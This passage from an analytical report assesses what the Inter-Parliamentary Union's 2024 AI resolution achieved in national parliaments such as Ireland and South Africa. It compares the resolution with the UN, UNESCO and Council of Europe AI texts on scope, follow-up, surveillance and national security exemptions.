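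The tracker's threshold is lower than "significant" suggests, since it counts reports, working groups and policy discussions as well as laws and inquiries. Algeria's entry consists of a 2024 amendment to a cybercrime law, a draft bill that had not yet reached parliament, and a seminar. China's entry mostly covers delegates' discussions at its legislature's annual session, plus rules government agencies issued in 2023.

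The tracker also does not separate what happened before the resolution from what came after. Bahrain's upper house approved an AI law in April 2024, six months before the Assembly voted, and Bahrain then proposed amendments to the IPU text. In that case, a parliament already working on AI may have influenced the resolution rather than the other way round.

Some entries describe new laws close to what the resolution requested. In April 2025 Chile raised penalties for psychological violence against women that involves AI or deepfakes. Colombia toughened its law on deepfake identity fraud in July 2025, and Cyprus restricted AI imitations of people without their consent in March 2026. None of these entries mentions the IPU resolution. Deepfakes were already causing public concern in many countries, so the timing of these laws is weak evidence that the resolution prompted them.

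### The missed or unpublished deadlines

The Kuala Lumpur progress updates could have filled this gap, but there is no public sign of them or of the status report. The CPA's account of the July meetings discusses the declaration but doesn't mention any updates. In October 2026 UNDP, another of the organizers, published *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, on parliaments' priorities, actions and need for support. UNDP presents it as a guidance note, not as the promised report. The organizers may have collected updates privately, but outsiders cannot use those to check who did what.

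### Ireland and South Africa

Convincing evidence of influence would be a bill, committee report or ministerial answer that cites the resolution as a reason for acting. Such evidence is hard to find, including for the two parliaments that the IPU chose for its first webinar. *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), the IPU's summary of the webinar, describes serious work in both countries but does not credit the resolution for it.

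Ireland has a parliamentary committee that deals only with AI and covers every government department, which is very close to the "specialized bodies" in paragraph 14 of the resolution. Its first interim report, published in December 2025, recommended stronger regulators and a body to monitor AI skills. The IPU dates the committee to November 2024, a month after the resolution, but Ireland held a general election that month, so the date needs checking against Irish records.

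Ireland had strong reasons of its own to set up such a committee. Some of the world's leading AI companies have a large presence there, and the country has to apply the EU's AI Act, for which it has chosen 15 regulators. James Geoghegan, the committee's deputy chair, cited these reasons when he explained its work. Ireland would probably have set up the committee without the IPU.

In South Africa, an existing committee on communications is scrutinizing the government's plans for a national AI policy. Its chair, Khusela Sangoni, traced the national debate to a presidential commission's work in 2022, before the resolution. The government released a draft policy in early 2026 but withdrew it after public comments, some of which pointed out that parts of it had been written using AI.

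The committee has also found that South Africa's privacy and cybercrime laws were not designed for harms such as algorithmic bias, and it intends to amend the law on electronic communications. Paragraph 6 requests this kind of review, but a committee examining a new national policy would have had to ask the same questions even without the resolution.

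## Comparison with the UN, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts

Several international texts on AI preceded the IPU's 2024 resolution. UNESCO set out ethical standards in 2021, and in the seven months before the IPU vote, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions and the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature. These texts cover much of the same ground as the IPU resolution but differ mainly in whom they address and what happens after adoption.

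### The other four texts

UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, is mainly about using AI to reach the UN's development goals for 2030. The United States introduced it, according to the United Nations, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution also encourages governments to have AI systems tested before release, support the labelling of AI-generated content where feasible, and promote human oversight of automated decisions.

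The UN General Assembly adopted the China-led resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on 1 July 2024. It encourages richer countries to help developing ones build AI skills and infrastructure, for example through training courses and joint research laboratories. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador thanked the Americans for their part but criticized a US proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

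UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* dates from 23 November 2021. It is much longer than the UN and IPU resolutions and covers both general values, such as human dignity, and policy advice on subjects including data, education and health. It mainly addresses member states but also offers guidance to companies and others who develop or use AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, produced the only treaty of the four. Its Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven states from outside Europe that helped to negotiate it, including Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States but no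 African states.

Governments that join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, governments can apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles and Ukraine the other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova attributes the treaty's coverage of public and private users of AI to the setting in which states negotiated it.

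| | IPU resolution | UN resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 | UNESCO Recommendation | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | Delegations of national parliaments | Governments in the UN General Assembly | Governments in UNESCO's General Conference | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers |
| Whom it addresses | Mainly parliaments, also the IPU | UN member states, with requests to companies, UN agencies and others | UNESCO member states, with guidance for companies and others | States that ratify it, and the EU |
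| Does it bind? | No | No | No, although member states have to report on it | Yes, once it is in force |
| Does it define AI? | No | No | It describes AI but does not fix a single definition | Yes |
| Military and national security uses | Mentions neither | Excludes military uses and does not mention national security | No general exclusion | Excludes national defence and lets parties exempt national security |
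| How compliance is followed | Annual survey of a rotating group of members, plus committee debates | No reports from states on what they did | State reports every four years and voluntary readiness assessments | State reports to a Conference of the Parties, plus national oversight bodies |

The Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The drafters took this wording from the OECD, and the Council of Europe says it excludes simpler software that only carries out rules written by people. The definition determines which systems the treaty covers, but not whether a government needs a new law. Parties can rely on general data protection or anti-discrimination law, much as a parliament can when it reports on the IPU resolution.

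### How each organization follows up

The Convention prescribes the most demanding follow-up, but none of it operates yet. Its final clauses require five ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states, fifteen of which have signed.

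The Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four countries had ratified it the day after that count, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

Once the Council of Europe treaty is in force, each party will have to report within two years on what it has done, and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments and the EU, will discuss problems and can make recommendations, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. The treaty also requires each party to have an independent body, with enough powers and staff, to oversee compliance at home. It contains no fines or other penalties, and a party can leave by giving about three months' notice.

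UNESCO's follow-up is already under way. Its constitution requires member states to submit each recommendation to their "competent authorities" within about a year and to report on what they have done. This resembles the duty that Article 7 of the IPU's Statutes places on parliaments. In practice, the competent authority for a new law is usually the legislature.

UNESCO also offers a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which the UN General Assembly noted in resolution 78/265. It is a long, voluntary questionnaire on a country's laws, institutions, economy, research and infrastructure, and dozens of governments have started or completed it. It identifies gaps, which is useful to MPs pressing for a law, but it does not assess compliance.

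The two General Assembly resolutions have no comparable process. Resolution 78/311 requests one report from the Secretary-General on the problems developing countries face in building AI capacity, to be prepared "within existing resources". Neither resolution requires a government to account for what it has done.

Both resolutions referred to the planned Global Digital Compact, which was adopted in September 2024. That month, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The compact included both proposals, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue as permanent channels for discussing AI.

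The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarize the evidence once a year without prescribing policy. Governments and others discuss its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue may influence what governments think they should do, but they have no mandate to check whether a government has followed resolution 78/265, and their remit does not include military AI.

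### If a government watches its opponents

Surveillance is a good basis for comparing these texts because they all address it. Suppose an interior ministry uses facial recognition on footage of demonstrations to identify opposition supporters, and tracks where they go.

Paragraph 18 of the IPU resolution calls such surveillance "unacceptable" if it is "unwarranted", and asks parliaments to speed up their efforts against it. Paragraph 5 recommends that national law provide recourse for victims. If parliament has not passed such a law, a victim can ask an MP to question the minister or demand an inquiry, but this is unlikely to help where the governing party controls the chamber. An opposition MP can also complain to the IPU committee that examines violations of parliamentarians' rights. That committee is decades older than the AI resolution and does not depend on it.

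In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly calls on all member states to "refrain from or cease" any AI system that cannot be run without breaking international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. This is more direct than paragraph 18 of the IPU resolution because it calls on governments themselves to stop. A ministry using facial recognition could reply that the technology can be operated lawfully and that the first criterion applies to systems rather than particular uses of them, but it would find the "undue risks" criterion harder to dismiss.

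The resolution encourages governments to promote redress for people harmed by automated decisions but creates no procedure for it. A victim's lawyer could cite it in a national court as evidence of what governments have agreed, although the court would not have to follow it. Resolution 78/311 would help less, because it says only in general terms that human rights "must be respected".

UNESCO's Recommendation addresses the case most clearly, stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". A system that scans everyone at a demonstration arguably fits that description even if the ministry is looking for only a few people. If the police follow only a handful of named opponents, the surveillance is less clearly "mass", though the Recommendation's general privacy provisions would still apply. A victim cannot bring a complaint under the Recommendation,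 but she could use it to challenge what her government tells UNESCO.

In the preamble to the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe opposes using AI "for repressive purposes", including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". Parties must protect privacy (Article 11) and people's fair access to public debate (Article 5). They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban (Article 16), though each party decides this for itself.

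Article 14 matters most to victims. It requires governments to document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and to give those affected enough information to contest decisions. It also requires "an effective possibility" of complaining to the competent authorities, which would be national because the Convention sets up no international court and gives individuals no right to complain to the Conference of the Parties.

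### The national security exemption

A ministry that wanted to avoid these duties would probably say that the demonstrators threaten national security. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes.

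Campaigners had objected to a national security exemption during the negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) argued that a separate exemption for AI was unjustified because human rights treaties already allow states to restrict rights for national security, provided that the restrictions have a clear basis in law and are necessary and proportionate. After the treaty opened for signature, *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticized Article 3(2) as a "blanket exemption".

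The article is narrower than that phrase suggests. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that ordinary police work remains covered as long as national security is not at stake, and that security activities which interfere with human rights must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate. But the Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and neither document says who decides whether national security is at stake.

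If the exemption applies, the victim loses the protection of the Convention's rules on information, complaints and oversight, and would have to rely on other human rights law. In a Council of Europe member state, she could eventually bring a case at the European Court of Human Rights, but she could have done that without the AI treaty. EU law would not necessarily protect her either, because the AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, according to a European Commission proposal published by EU Monitor.

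The IPU resolution and resolution 78/265 contain no such exemption, so their text covers this case more fully than the treaty's. Governments could accept the broader wording more easily because nobody can enforce it.

### Does it help to address legislators?

The main argument for the IPU resolution is that the other texts depend on parliaments but barely address them. In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly invites companies, the media, universities and individuals to help develop rules for AI, but does not mention parliaments. Resolution 78/311 does not mention them either, and the Convention places its duties on states and the EU without naming legislatures.

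Legislators can decide whether a treaty takes effect. The European Parliament had to consent before the EU could ratify the Convention, and it did so by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026) dates the vote to 11 March 2026. The EU ratified two months later. Ukraine signed in May 2025, but the treaty cannot take effect there until its parliament ratifies it, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025).

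The IPU resolution does not ask parliaments to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and the Standing Committee rejected requests from four delegations to mention it. MPs in the 20 signatories that have not ratified the convention therefore cannot cite a specific IPU request to do so. The Secretariat included it in a reading list for the Tashkent debate, though, where the IPU also described "establishing binding agreements" as a continuing challenge.

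There was a reasonable case for leaving the Council of Europe treaty out of the resolution, because most of the parliaments in the IPU could not have acted on a request to ratify it. Until the treaty enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped to negotiate it can join. After that, other countries will need an invitation, which requires the consent of all the existing parties.

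The Council of Europe involved legislators before the IPU did, through its Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of MPs from its member states. *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2024) shows that governments sent the Assembly the draft treaty for an opinion in March 2024. The IPU's advantage is its reach. MPs from Kenya, Thailand and South Africa, whose governments did not negotiate the Convention, could speak or propose amendments in the IPU's committee. By contrast, the United States has signed the Convention and would normally need the Senate's consent to ratify it, but Congress was not a member of the IPU when the IPU adopted the resolution.

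### How much of it is new?

Critics can fairly say that the IPU resolution repeats a good deal from the UN texts. Paragraph 12, on linguistic and cultural diversity, matches a passage in UN resolution 78/265 almost word for word. The South African delegation proposed this paragraph to the IPU, and South Africa co-sponsored the UN text. The IPU resolution and both UN resolutions also open with the same line on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

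The Swiss wording in paragraph 4, "adopt or maintain", also appears throughout the Framework Convention. The phrase is common in treaties, so this does not prove that the Swiss delegation took it from there.

Repeating a commitment that governments have already made can be useful if it brings that commitment to legislators. The IPU text is harder to defend where it is weaker than its predecessors. The UN General Assembly endorsed human oversight of AI systems without a vote in March 2024. Seven months later, the IPU committee left out similar proposals from Finland and Thailand. The Council of Europe Convention requires parties to protect democratic processes, and its Explanatory Report refers to disinformation and free and fair elections, which the IPU's operative paragraphs omit.

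The resolution goes further on some subjects. The IPU urges legislation on intimate deepfakes, which neither the UN resolutions nor the Convention mentions. It also proposes training MPs and setting up specialized parliamentary bodies, and those texts contain no similar proposals.

Whether the complaint about weak follow-up is fair depends on which text the IPU resolution is compared with. UNESCO's system is firmer, because its member states have a constitutional duty to report and it offers them a detailed method for finding gaps. The General Assembly asked for less than the IPU did, since it has no regular survey of what governments have done about resolution 78/265. The Council of Europe's convention will be stricter than any of these once it takes effect, but for now it has no Conference of the Parties and no reports to examine. The IPU already keeps a public list of what parliaments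 are doing, though it is generous about what it includes.
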